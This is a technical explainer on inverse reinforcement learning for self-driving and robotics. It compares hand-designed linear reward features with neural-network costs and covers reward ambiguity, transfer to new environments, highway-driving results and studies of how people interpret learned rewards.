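# Learned Objectives in Driving and Robotics: Neural Networks versus Hand-Designed Features

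## How an objective is learned from behaviour, and what form it can take

A self-driving car or a robot arm chooses its movements by scoring possible courses of action and taking one that scores well. The function that produces the scores is the machine's objective. Engineers call it a cost when low values are good and a reward when high values are good, and changing the sign turns one into the other. The function scores a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions over time. For a car, the trajectory includes its position, its speed and how far the wheel is turned at each moment.

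An engineer can write the objective by hand or learn it from people, either by recording demonstrations (trajectories of someone doing the task) or by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Inferring an objective from observed behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Control engineers have worked on versions of the problem since the 1960s and call it inverse optimal control.

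Anyone learning an objective from behaviour first has to choose what kind of function it can be. The older choice is a weighted sum of features designed by an engineer, such as speed or distance to the lane centre, with only the weights learned from data. The newer choice is a neural network, which can represent far more objectives but is much harder to interpret. The two approaches share almost all of their mathematics, so it is possible to see exactly where they differ.

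### Why learn an objective

Most drivers could list what matters on a highway. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and from pedestrians, driving at a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. It is harder to weigh these against each other, for example to decide how many metres of following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng said that although they could drive competently, they could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

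Behavioural cloning skips the objective and copies the person's actions directly. On a highway, replaying an expert's path is useless because the traffic is different every time, and a rule fitted to recorded actions offers little guidance in situations that nobody recorded. IRL rests on the hope that the reward describes the task more compactly than the actions do and carries over better to new situations. Abbeel and Ng tested the first part of this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried reward. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while an algorithm that repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The test favoured their method because the true reward was a weighted sum of the same 64 features that the method used.

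The modern form of the problem dates from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in a given domain. They began with a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, and characterised every reward under which that policy is optimal. Very many rewards qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

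Abbeel and Ng found a way to get useful behaviour without settling which reward is the true one. Suppose the reward in state $s$ is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values. For any policy $\pi$, add up the features along its trajectories, discounting later steps by a factor $\gamma$ below one, and take the average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

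These are the policy's feature expectations, and the policy's total expected reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a machine's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its total expected reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most one. The machine can therefore match the expert's performance without identifying the expert's reward. The algorithm alternates between guessing weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the greatest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops once the margin is small.

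Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator with 15 features, five for the car's lane (counting the two verges) and ten for the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind. Two minutes of driving per style were enough for the algorithm to imitate five styles, some of them deliberately bad. Many of the learned weights made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a polite driver and +0.234 for one who hit as many cars as possible. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, the algorithm assigned −0.28 to the left lane and −0.51 to the right, though the driver had used neither lane and the style contained no preference between them. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees the behaviour, but they warned that it guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

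### The maximum entropy model and its gradient

Matching feature expectations leaves a second gap. Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same average features, and nothing in the condition selects one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed taking the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, among all those that match the expert's average features. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others for reasons that the features do not supply. The distribution that solves this problem has a simple form. Written with a cost $C$ for the trajectory $\tau$, it is

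$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-C(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(-C(\tau'))$$

where $Z$ adds up the same exponential over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.72. Physicists use the same expression with energy in place of cost, and for that reason some researchers call $C$ an energy function, among them Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, who apply the model to highway driving with both linear and neural costs.

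The model can learn from imperfect experts. It treats a clumsy demonstration as an unlikely trajectory, whereas the margin methods have trouble when no reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. It also compares whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Their model assigns each route a probability of one third. A model that scores one action at a time assigns one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, only because of how the roads fork.

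When actions have uncertain outcomes, entropy over trajectories includes the randomness of the world, which biases the model towards risky behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues' later version of the formula, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of IRL.

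Learning means adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of the cost until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. For $n$ demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ that start from the same situation, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_\theta(\tau_i) - \log Z$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is minus the gradient of the cost, averaged over the model's own trajectories. Hence

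$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\nabla C_\theta(\tau)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla C_\theta(\tau_i)$$

The first term comes from trajectories that are likely under the current cost, and the second comes from the demonstrated trajectories. If the demonstrations start from different situations, the learner computes the difference between the two terms for each one and averages the results. A step along the gradient raises the cost of the model's own trajectories and lowers the cost of the demonstrated ones, and learning stops when the two terms agree.

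For a linear cost $C = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$, the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights is the feature vector $\phi(\tau)$, so the formula becomes the model's average features minus the demonstrators' average features. If trajectories drawn from the model stray 1.2 metres from the lane centre on average and people stray 0.4 metres, the weight on that distance increases. At the optimum the averages match, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition, so their performance guarantee also applies here. With deterministic dynamics the problem is also convex, so the learner can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

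A network changes less than one might expect. Let the cost of a trajectory be the sum of a network's outputs $c_\theta(s)$ over the states it passes through, and let $D(s)$ be the average number of visits to state $s$. Then the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s \big[D_{\text{model}}(s) - D_{\text{people}}(s)\big]\, \nabla c_\theta(s)$$

The bracket is the error signal at the network's output. If the model's trajectories cross a patch of road more often than people do, the cost of that patch should rise, and backpropagation carries the correction back through the layers exactly as it would a classification error. Replacing $\nabla c_\theta(s)$ with a fixed list of features recovers feature matching. Using a network sacrifices convexity and the short list of weights. It also removes some protection against overfitting, because a linear cost can respond only to differences in the average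 features, while a flexible enough network can respond to every difference in where the trajectories go, including those that arise by chance in a small sample.

In both cases, the model's side of the comparison takes the most computation, because each update requires solving a planning problem to find which trajectories are likely under the current cost function. On a network of discrete states, Ziebart and colleagues did this in two sweeps, one backwards from the destination to compute action probabilities and one forwards to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. With continuous controls, researchers draw samples or use an optimiser.

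Ziebart and colleagues tried the linear version on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Twelve weeks of GPS data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving on a map with over 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method. These gains are modest, and the readability of the learned weights is more striking. The team converted the weights into seconds, which shows how much delay a driver would accept to avoid a hard left turn. They also found an additional penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

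Economists had derived the same probabilities in a different way. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, a person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best, so the choices look random. Rawat and Rust show that under standard assumptions the two traditions have equivalent formulas. They differ in how the randomness is interpreted. Someone who takes the cheaper route 80% of the time may be a little erratic, or may have good reasons on the other days that no feature records, but the fitted weights are the same in both cases.

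### Two options, two weights, and no unique answer

In a minimal example, an expert chooses between option A, with features (1, 0), and option B, with features (0, 1). The cost is $w_1$ times the first feature plus $w_2$ times the second, so A has cost $w_1$ and B has cost $w_2$. The expert picks A 80% of the time.

The weights start at (1, 1), so both options have the same cost and the model picks each half the time. Its average features are therefore (0.5, 0.5), while the expert's are (0.8, 0.2). The gradient is the model's average minus the expert's, (−0.3, +0.3). One step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.7, 1.3), and the probability of A becomes $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 0.65. A second step gives weights of roughly (0.55, 1.45) and a probability of 0.71. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.8, where the gradient is zero.

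That happens when $w_2 - w_1 = \ln 4 = 1.386$. Only this difference affects the fit, so weights of (0, 1.386) and (3, 4.386) match the expert's choices equally well, and further data from the same choice could not separate them. The final weights depend on the starting point. From (1, 1) the procedure ends at about (0.31, 1.69), because the two entries of the gradient always cancel and the sum of the weights stays at 2.

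Two objectives that gave identical predictions for every observed choice can give opposite predictions for a new one, such as a choice between options with features (2, 0) and (0, 1). With weights (0, 1.386), the options have costs of 0 and 1.386, and the model picks the first 80% of the time. With weights (3, 4.386), the costs are 6 and 4.386, and it picks the first 17% of the time. In the original choice, the features of each option summed to 1, so raising both weights by 3 raised the costs of A and B equally and did not change the model's behaviour. In the new choice, the features sum to 2 and 1, so the same change adds 6 to the first option's cost but only 3 to the second's.

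This is reward ambiguity, and it is present with two features, a perfectly specified model and unlimited data. It gets worse as the form of the objective becomes more flexible. The general result concerns what researchers call potential shaping. Take any reward $r(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$, pick any function $h$ of the state, and form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

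where $s'$ is the next state. It is as if the agent received a payment of $h$ on entering each state and paid it back on leaving. Along a trajectory the payments cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best behaviour under $r'$ is the best behaviour under $r$. Since $h$ is arbitrary, there is one free number for every state. In a problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions a completely general reward has 5,000 entries, while the expert's action probabilities contain only 4,000 independent numbers. A thousand quantities stay undetermined however long one watches.

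The form the designer chooses for the reward narrows the set of equally good answers. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) write this set as the intersection of the permitted class with the shaped versions of the true reward. With a handful of features, few shaping functions are weighted sums of those features, so the intersection may be a line or a single point. A large network can approximate nearly every shaping function, so nearly all the shaped rewards remain possible answers. However, a small class may not contain the true reward, in which case the data can strongly support a wrong answer.

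A fully flexible reward can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, used as a reward, always reproduces the expert's behaviour. This reward only restates the policy. It equals the true reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the present state, and those values depend on the roads, vehicles and physics of the expert's environment. If an unrestricted network is trained on demonstrations from one environment, nothing prevents it from learning this reward instead of the true one.

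### What a weighted sum cannot represent

An objective with a few features and a weight for each is less ambiguous than a more flexible one, but it cannot express some ordinary preferences, such as that of a driver who minds speed only near an obstacle. Let $f$ be 1 when the car is fast and 0 when it is slow, and let $n$ be 1 when an obstacle is near and 0 when it is far.

| Situation | Driver's cost | Best linear fit | Product $f \times n$ | One network unit, $\max(0, f+n-1)$ |
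|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, far | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, far | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, near | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, near | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

In a weighted sum, the extra penalty for going fast is the same wherever the car is. The driver's extra penalty is 0 far from an obstacle and 1 near it, and no pair of weights can produce both. A least-squares fit penalises speed by half a unit everywhere, so a planner that used it would drive too slowly on an empty road and too fast beside a parked lorry. More demonstrations would make the estimate of the weights more precise but would not correct this error.

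Abbeel and Ng showed that the performance their method loses to such a mismatch is at most proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the best weighted sum. This bound is reassuring when the difference is small, but in the obstacle example the weighted sum leaves out most of what the driver cares about.

An engineer who notices the problem can add the product $f \times n$ as a third feature and let the learner find its weight. The cost is then still a weighted sum that anyone can read. Alternatively, a network can learn the interaction without being given that feature, and a single hidden unit that computes $\max(0, f+n-1)$ is enough. The engineer's fix requires someone to think of the interaction, and 20 features already make 190 pairs to consider.

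Both repairs fit the four situations exactly, but they differ elsewhere. At half speed and half nearness, the product is 0.25 and the network unit gives 0. At twice the training speed on an open road, with $f = 2$ and $n = 0$, the product is 0 and the network unit gives 1, a full penalty for a situation that the driver does not mind at all. The added expressiveness has made the objective ambiguous again. Demonstrations at intermediate speeds would resolve the first difference, but resolving the second would require either demonstrations at very high speed on open roads or prior knowledge. The engineer who wrote down the product supplied that knowledge, perhaps without noticing.

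### Inputs and the rule that combines them

Designing a learned objective involves two separate decisions, which discussions of "features versus networks" often conflate. The first is whether the inputs are quantities an engineer designed or the raw state, such as camera pixels, laser returns or joint angles. The second is whether a weighted sum or a network combines them, and both methods have been used with both kinds of input.

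| | Combined by a weighted sum | Combined by a network |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed features** | Readable weights; interactions only where an engineer adds them | Learns interactions; cannot use anything the features omit |
| **Raw state** | One weight per state can represent any reward, but says nothing about states without data; a weight per pixel is close to useless | Can use anything in the input, including patterns that nobody intended |

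The choice of features limits what the combination rule can achieve. If two situations have identical feature values, every function of those features gives them identical costs, whether that function is a sum or a network with a billion parameters. A robot whose features omit the height at which it carries a cup cannot learn to keep the cup low, and a better combination rule does not fix this kind of misspecified feature set. In the speed example, the inputs contained everything necessary, and the problem was the combination rule.

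How expressive a linear objective is depends on its features. Abbeel and Ng noted that if every pair of state and action has its own feature, a weighted sum can represent any reward. Such a table of weights is as flexible as the largest network but generalises worse, because the weight for a state that no trajectory visits keeps its initial value. The usual linear cost is rigid because it has few features, each of which takes meaningful values across many situations. These features also make the cost readable, since a person can interpret a weight only if they understand the feature it applies to.

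The last layer of most networks is a weighted sum of the quantities that the earlier layers compute, so a neural cost can also be described as a linear cost over learned features. An engineer can train the earlier layers on another task, freeze them, and learn only the final weights from demonstrations. The resulting cost has few free parameters, and feature matching applies to it exactly, but nobody designed the features and their meaning may be obscure. When a study reports that networks beat linear costs, it is therefore useful to check whether it changed the features, the rule that combines them, or both. Xu and colleagues keep the designed features fixed and change only the combination rule, so their comparison isolates the effect of that rule. A study that moves from ten designed features to a network on raw camera images changes both.

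### When a learned reward carries over to a new environment

Reward ambiguity matters mainly when a machine works somewhere other than where people demonstrated the task. Rawat and Rust give the example of an autonomous vehicle whose reward is learned from city driving. If that reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and fail on rural roads. Shaping is harmless only while actions keep the same consequences. If the consequences change, rewards that were equivalent can lead to different behaviour. Theorists describe an environment by its transition law, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. They consider a learned reward transferable to a new law if the behaviour it leads to there is close to the best possible under the expert's true reward.

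For experts who follow the maximum entropy model, the theory is fairly complete. Perfect knowledge of one expert's behaviour in one environment identifies the reward up to shaping, but exact transfer to any environment requires knowing the reward up to an added constant. The first of the two main ways to learn this is to observe experts with the same reward in two environments that differ enough.

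In the two-option example, a second environment helps by adding a second equation for the two unknown weights. The first choice fixed $w_2 - w_1$ at 1.386. Suppose the learner also sees the expert choose between (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the expert takes (0, 1) 80% of the time, then $w_2 - 2w_1$ is also 1.386, and the only solution is (0, 1.386). If the expert takes it 17% of the time, the solution is (3, 4.386). In full-sized problems, the corresponding requirement is a yes-or-no condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two environments' transition laws. With perfect knowledge of the experts, this condition is sufficient.

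Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the rank condition is not enough with a finite set of demonstrations. Suppose the second choice were between (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), barely different from the first. In principle, two equations still determine both weights. But if the true rate in the second choice is 80% and the learner measures 79.5%, its estimate of $w_1$ jumps from 0 to about 3.1. Even with 6,400 recorded choices, the measured rate has a standard error of half a percentage point. Their own example has two states, and the expert's true reward is 1 for being in the second state. The actions have no effect on where the agent goes in the first training environment, and very little in the other. The rank condition holds, but a reward with exactly the wrong sign fits the expert's behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the actions matter, an agent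 with the reversed reward falls short by about 4.8, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are, using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. With demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments, a reward that fits all the experts well enough transfers to any transition law. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the original law. The single-expert result is the relevant one for most driving and robotics data sets, which come from one kind of vehicle or one robot arm.

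The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), addresses which environments to use for demonstrations. It considers a laboratory that can easily change friction, an object's mass or the state of a simulated road, but where a skilled operator's time is expensive. The algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the directions in which the reward weights are still poorly known. In the two-option example, raising both weights together is such a direction, because the likelihood doesn't change along it and only a different choice problem can make it vary. The transfer error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of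 rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. For environments outside the set, the same rate holds up to a bias that further rounds cannot remove. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. All of this assumes that the reward is linear in features known beforehand.

The other way to pin down a reward is to restrict its form. Rawat and Rust describe a design by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2018) that does this by splitting the learned function into two networks, one for the reward and one for the shaping term. The shaping network can absorb whatever depends on the training environment, and the engineer discards it after training. In a simulated test, a four-legged walker trained by an imitation method without this split failed completely once two of its legs stopped working.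 With the separated reward, the walker could learn a new crawling gait. The proof behind the design requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends on the state alone. Otherwise the separation is only approximate, as with a driving cost that depends on the action because it penalises hard steering or braking.

Often a designer has only one environment and no defensible way to restrict the reward, but the robot must act somewhere new. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat this as a decision under uncertainty over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They observe that most IRL methods return an arbitrary fitting reward and treat it as the true one, which works if the guess is lucky. A cautious designer could instead choose the behaviour with the least bad worst case over all fitting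 rewards, but that behaviour tends to be overly cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, and derive a formula for the centroid of a bounded subset of the fitting rewards, which the robot can then use for planning. Averaging still requires a judgement about which rewards to include and how to weight them. The obvious choice, equal weight for every reward with entries between −1 and 1, favours some expert behaviours over others before any demonstrations are observed.

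## Highway driving: ten designed features combined linearly or by a network

Highway driving provides a fairly clean comparison of linear and neural-network cost functions. Xu and colleagues built one cost function as a weighted sum of ten designed features and two as neural networks that took the same features as input. They trained each on recorded driving, then measured how closely a planner using it reproduced the recorded path.

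Two of the features measure the car's distance from a goal point, one in longitude and one in latitude. Three measure the car's distance from the lane centre, the gap between its speed and the speed limit, and the difference between its heading and the lane's direction. Four measure the size of the acceleration, the size of the steering input, and the change in each since the previous moment. The tenth is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

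The main data set contains 44,000 four-second trajectories, sampled every tenth of a second. An autonomous vehicle collected them on repeated trips along one stretch of highway in Massachusetts, with curved lanes and mostly static scenes. The second set, NGSIM US-101, covers 45 minutes of highway traffic in which vehicles interact much more. It contains 96,512 five-second trajectories, with one second of history and four seconds to predict. These recordings include positions but no steering or acceleration, so Xu and colleagues reconstructed the controls with a vehicle model. The reconstructed paths, which the team treated as noise-free, differ from the recorded positions by 0.97 metres (root mean square).

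### Learning the cost by sampling

The planner chooses steering and acceleration, and a standard model that treats the car as a bicycle converts them into a path. Learning repeats these steps on batches of 1,024 recordings:

1. Take the recent history from a recording and make a rough guess at the controls for the next few seconds, such as holding the last observed ones.
2. Run the controls through the vehicle model, compute the ten features along the resulting path, and calculate its cost.
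3. Work backwards through the path to find how a small change in each control would alter the total cost. An early turn of the wheel shifts every later position, so the calculation includes its effect on later costs.
4. Move the controls slightly in the direction that lowers the cost and add random noise. Then recompute the path and repeat, 64 times in all.
5. Compare the final trajectories with the recorded ones and adjust the parameters of the cost.

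The noisy downhill movement is called Langevin dynamics. With controls $u$, step size $\delta$ and random noise $z$, each update is

$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\frac{\partial C}{\partial u} + \delta z$$

The noise keeps the controls from settling into a nearby minimum of the cost, so after enough steps they approximate a random draw from the maximum entropy model. The last step of the loop then applies the gradient from the previous section, which for a linear cost amounts to matching average features.

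### The combination rule and the fitting method

The first network is small, with two hidden layers, and computes a cost for each frame from that frame's ten features. The second is a convolutional network over the whole trajectory, so it can penalise patterns that span several frames, such as a swerve followed by a correction. The table gives the root-mean-square position error, in metres, on held-out Massachusetts trajectories.

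| Cost | Fitting method | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant velocity) | none | 0.340 | 0.544 | 1.023 |
| Linear | Laplace approximation | 0.386 | 0.617 | 0.987 |
| Linear | iLQR solver | 0.307 | 0.491 | 0.786 |
| Linear | Gradient descent | 0.257 | 0.413 | 0.660 |
| Linear | Langevin sampling | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.637 |
| Network, frame by frame | Langevin sampling | 0.237 | 0.379 | 0.607 |
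| Convolutional network | Langevin sampling | 0.234 | 0.372 | 0.572 |

Both networks beat the weighted sum at every horizon. After three seconds, the frame-by-frame network is 3 centimetres (about 5%) closer to the recorded path than the weighted sum, and the convolutional network is 6.5 centimetres (about 10%) closer. Judging by their layer sizes, the networks have roughly 4,900 and 174,000 parameters, while the weighted sum has ten. The convolutional network's additional gain could come from processing the whole trajectory or from its larger size.

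The fitting method made a much larger difference. The Laplace approximation replaces the cost around each demonstration with a quadratic, which gives the sum over all possible trajectories an exact formula. Xu and colleagues consider it too inaccurate for the costs in this task. They dropped the approximation but kept the same solver, iLQR, which repeatedly solves a simplified version of the planning problem. The error fell from 0.987 to 0.786 metres, and Langevin sampling reduced it further to 0.637. The cost was linear throughout, and the total improvement of 35 centimetres is more than five times what the convolutional network added. Going from 32 sampling steps to 64 cut the linear cost's error from 0.672 to 0.636, a difference about as large as the frame-by-frame network made. Anyone who compares a linear cost from one paper with a neural cost from another could easily credit the network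 with an improvement that came from better fitting.

Xu and colleagues take the networks' advantage as a sign of connections between the features and across time. That is plausible, but a network can also respond nonlinearly to a single feature. In a weighted sum, moving from 50 to 51 metres from an obstacle changes the total by the same amount as moving from 2 to 3. A network can learn that only the second change matters, without combining any features. Adding squares and products of the features to the linear cost would have helped separate these explanations, and might have closed some of the gap.

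The comparison of cost forms may have understated the networks' advantage because it used the quieter Massachusetts road, and interactions such as "fast and near an obstacle" should matter most in busy traffic. On US-101 the team reported results for the linear cost, whose error at three seconds was 0.880 metres. In that test the planner was given the other vehicles' future movements, and those vehicles did not react to it. When the team planned for all vehicles at once, the error rose to 1.229 metres.

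The results don't show how well raw inputs would work, because both networks took the designed features as input. One competing method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), didn't use the designed features. It trains one network to choose actions and another to distinguish the first network's driving from the recorded driving. Its error of 0.977 at three seconds was barely better than assuming constant velocity. But GAIL differs from the other methods in too many ways for this result to be evidence against raw inputs, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of designing GAIL's several networks.

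The study also did not test whether the learned costs transfer to new roads. Xu and colleagues split each data set at random, so the test trajectories come from the same roads as the training ones, and on the Massachusetts road possibly from the same trips. They constructed six unusual situations, including sudden braking ahead and a vehicle cutting in. The planned car went round a braking vehicle when the lanes beside it were free, and braked when there were cars on both sides. These responses were sensible, but the team did not compare linear and neural costs in these situations.

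The networks took about 10 minutes per pass through the training data, while the linear cost took 3. Over 40 passes, that is nearly seven hours instead of two, which is hardly a reason to reject a network. A stronger reason to accept the linear cost's slightly larger error would be that people can learn something from its ten weights.

### Reading the weights

Interpreting a learned weight requires knowing the scale of its feature. Xu and colleagues divided each feature by its average before learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average distance from the lane centre is 0.4 metres, the average gap to the speed limit is 4 metres per second, and both learned weights are 1. The cost is then 2.5 per metre of lane error and 0.25 per metre per second of speed error, so this driver would accept a further 10 metres per second of speed error to avoid one more metre of lane error. On a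 road where the average speed gap is 8 metres per second, the same preferences would give a speed weight of 2. Xu and colleagues normalised their two data sets separately, so weights from the two roads can't be compared without first converting them back to physical units.

Each converted weight gives the change in reward per unit of its feature, and only the ratios between weights affect which trajectory is best. *CRED* (2026), a study in which people teach robots by choosing between pairs of trajectories, scales its weight vectors to length one for this reason. In its tabletop task, the intended reward has a weight of −0.1 for each point of the path above fruit, −2 for each point above electronics, and −1 for path length. Because the reward is linear, it is easy to check that one point above electronics is as bad as twenty above fruit, or two units of extra length.

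In the maximum entropy model, larger weights overall mean that the driver is more consistent or that the features capture the driver's reasons better, not that the driver cares more. If the model predicts that an expert will pick the better of two options 80% of the time, doubling every weight raises that prediction to 94%.

Correlated features are a more serious problem. Suppose that on a highway the steering input and the change in steering always rise and fall together, so that the two features are equal on every trajectory a car could plausibly follow there. Any two weights that sum to 2 then fit equally well. They disagree as soon as the features separate:

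| Weights (steering, change in steering) | Highway, features (1, 1) | Long tight bend, features (3, 1) | Quick wobble, features (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 12 | −4 |

Someone who read the last row literally would conclude that the driver likes to jerk the wheel, and a planner that used those weights off the highway would jerk it. Real features are rarely this closely tied, but when they nearly are, the data determine the sum of the weights well but the individual weights poorly. A second training run may then produce quite different weights with almost the same prediction error.

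Weights also reflect the effects of whatever the features omit. If drivers slow down in rain and no feature records rain, the learner will underestimate how much they dislike driving below the speed limit, because the fitted weight reflects both their preference and the weather.

Presenting a range of weights would be more honest than presenting a single list, and some methods produce a range naturally. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) learns linear weights from preferences. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights must give A at least as high a reward as B, which rules out everything on one side of a plane in the space of weights. Further answers rule out more, leaving a region of weights consistent with every answer. The method depends on linearity, because with a general network the boundaries would no longer be flat. The framework leaves any nonlinearity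 to the features, following an argument that Ng and Russell made in 2000.

### How well people understand linear rewards

Even well-determined weights are useful only if people can understand them. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT compared a broad range of ways to explain rewards with different numbers of features. More features increased people's mental workload and worsened their understanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, which supports using readable weights, but giving them all or nearly all of it also increased the workload. Abstractions, which group related features together, were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the reward was complicated.

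Understanding a reward has at least two parts. Sanneman's thesis *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) describes a statistical analysis that separated knowing the features and their weights from knowing what behaviour they lead to. A person who has memorised all ten highway weights has the first kind of knowledge. To predict whether the car will overtake, they would also have to estimate the features of each possible manoeuvre and calculate their weighted sum, as the planner does.

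*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), a follow-up experiment, tested both whether people could tell which features mattered and whether they could plan with that knowledge. In the first task, 51 people saw simplified maps of the rewards on a grid of 25 squares, with the squares grouped into between one and eight regions. They ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could find. The less accurately a map conveyed the true rewards, the worse they did at both. The correlations with the map's error were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking, depending on how the rewards were arranged, and −0.68 and −0.63 for the quality of the path. In a second task, 47 people learned rewards attached to colours and planned a route to collect coloured samples. More accurate explanations again went with better rankings, but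 not significantly with better routes. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the more complicated display was the reason. The participants saw maps of rewards, not lists of driving weights, so the numbers don't carry over directly to the highway case, but they do suggest that people can understand which features matter without being able to work out what to do.

Named features can help people correct a reward as well as understand it. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a robot demonstrations to improve its reward, and the reward improved on average only when the robot named the features it was uncertain about. The demonstrations also became more variable on the features the robot had not named, apparently because people paid less attention to those features. A learner that treated these demonstrations as equally informative about every feature would make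 incorrect inferences.

A neural cost has no comparable list. Some tools highlight the inputs that most affect a network's output, while Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, present pairs of trajectories with their rewards. If a car that drives straight receives 4 and an alternative in which it swerves receives 2, a person can guess that the reward penalises swerving. They tested such pairs in a simulated rescue from a burning building, using a second neural network in place of a person. After 800 pairs, the second network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward's actual values. That is well above chance but leaves much of the reward unexplained, and the second network needed 46 handcrafted features to reach that correlation.

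### Linear costs inside a planner

Engineers have another reason to prefer weighted sums in model-predictive control, which many robots use. The controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) argues that a linear cost fits easily into these controllers' solvers and is easier to interpret. Fast solvers rely on the slope and curvature of the cost at each moment. With a weighted sum, they can get both by adding up the known slopes and curvatures of the features. Xu and colleagues' convolutional network doesn't suit these solvers because its cost is not a sum of separate costs for each moment.

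Mehrdad and colleagues' method learns from a single demonstration. It plans a trajectory with the current weights, compares it with the demonstration, and adjusts the weights without letting any become negative. It keeps an adjustment only if the next planned trajectory is closer to the demonstration in its features or cost. In a simulated reaching task with a seven-joint Kuka arm, four obstacles and 37 features, the method needed 14 trajectories and 22 seconds. One earlier method needed 55 trajectories and 51 seconds, and another needed 20 trajectories and 100 seconds.

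When the earlier methods failed, a person could trace the robot's odd behaviour to a particular weight and see what to change, which would be much harder with 174,000 parameters. In the arm task, one method left the robot standing almost still. The researchers found that it put too much weight on a feature that penalises large values of the robot's state, which opposed the feature that rewards reaching the goal. The other method put so much weight on avoiding obstacles that the arm didn't move at all until the researchers capped the weights.

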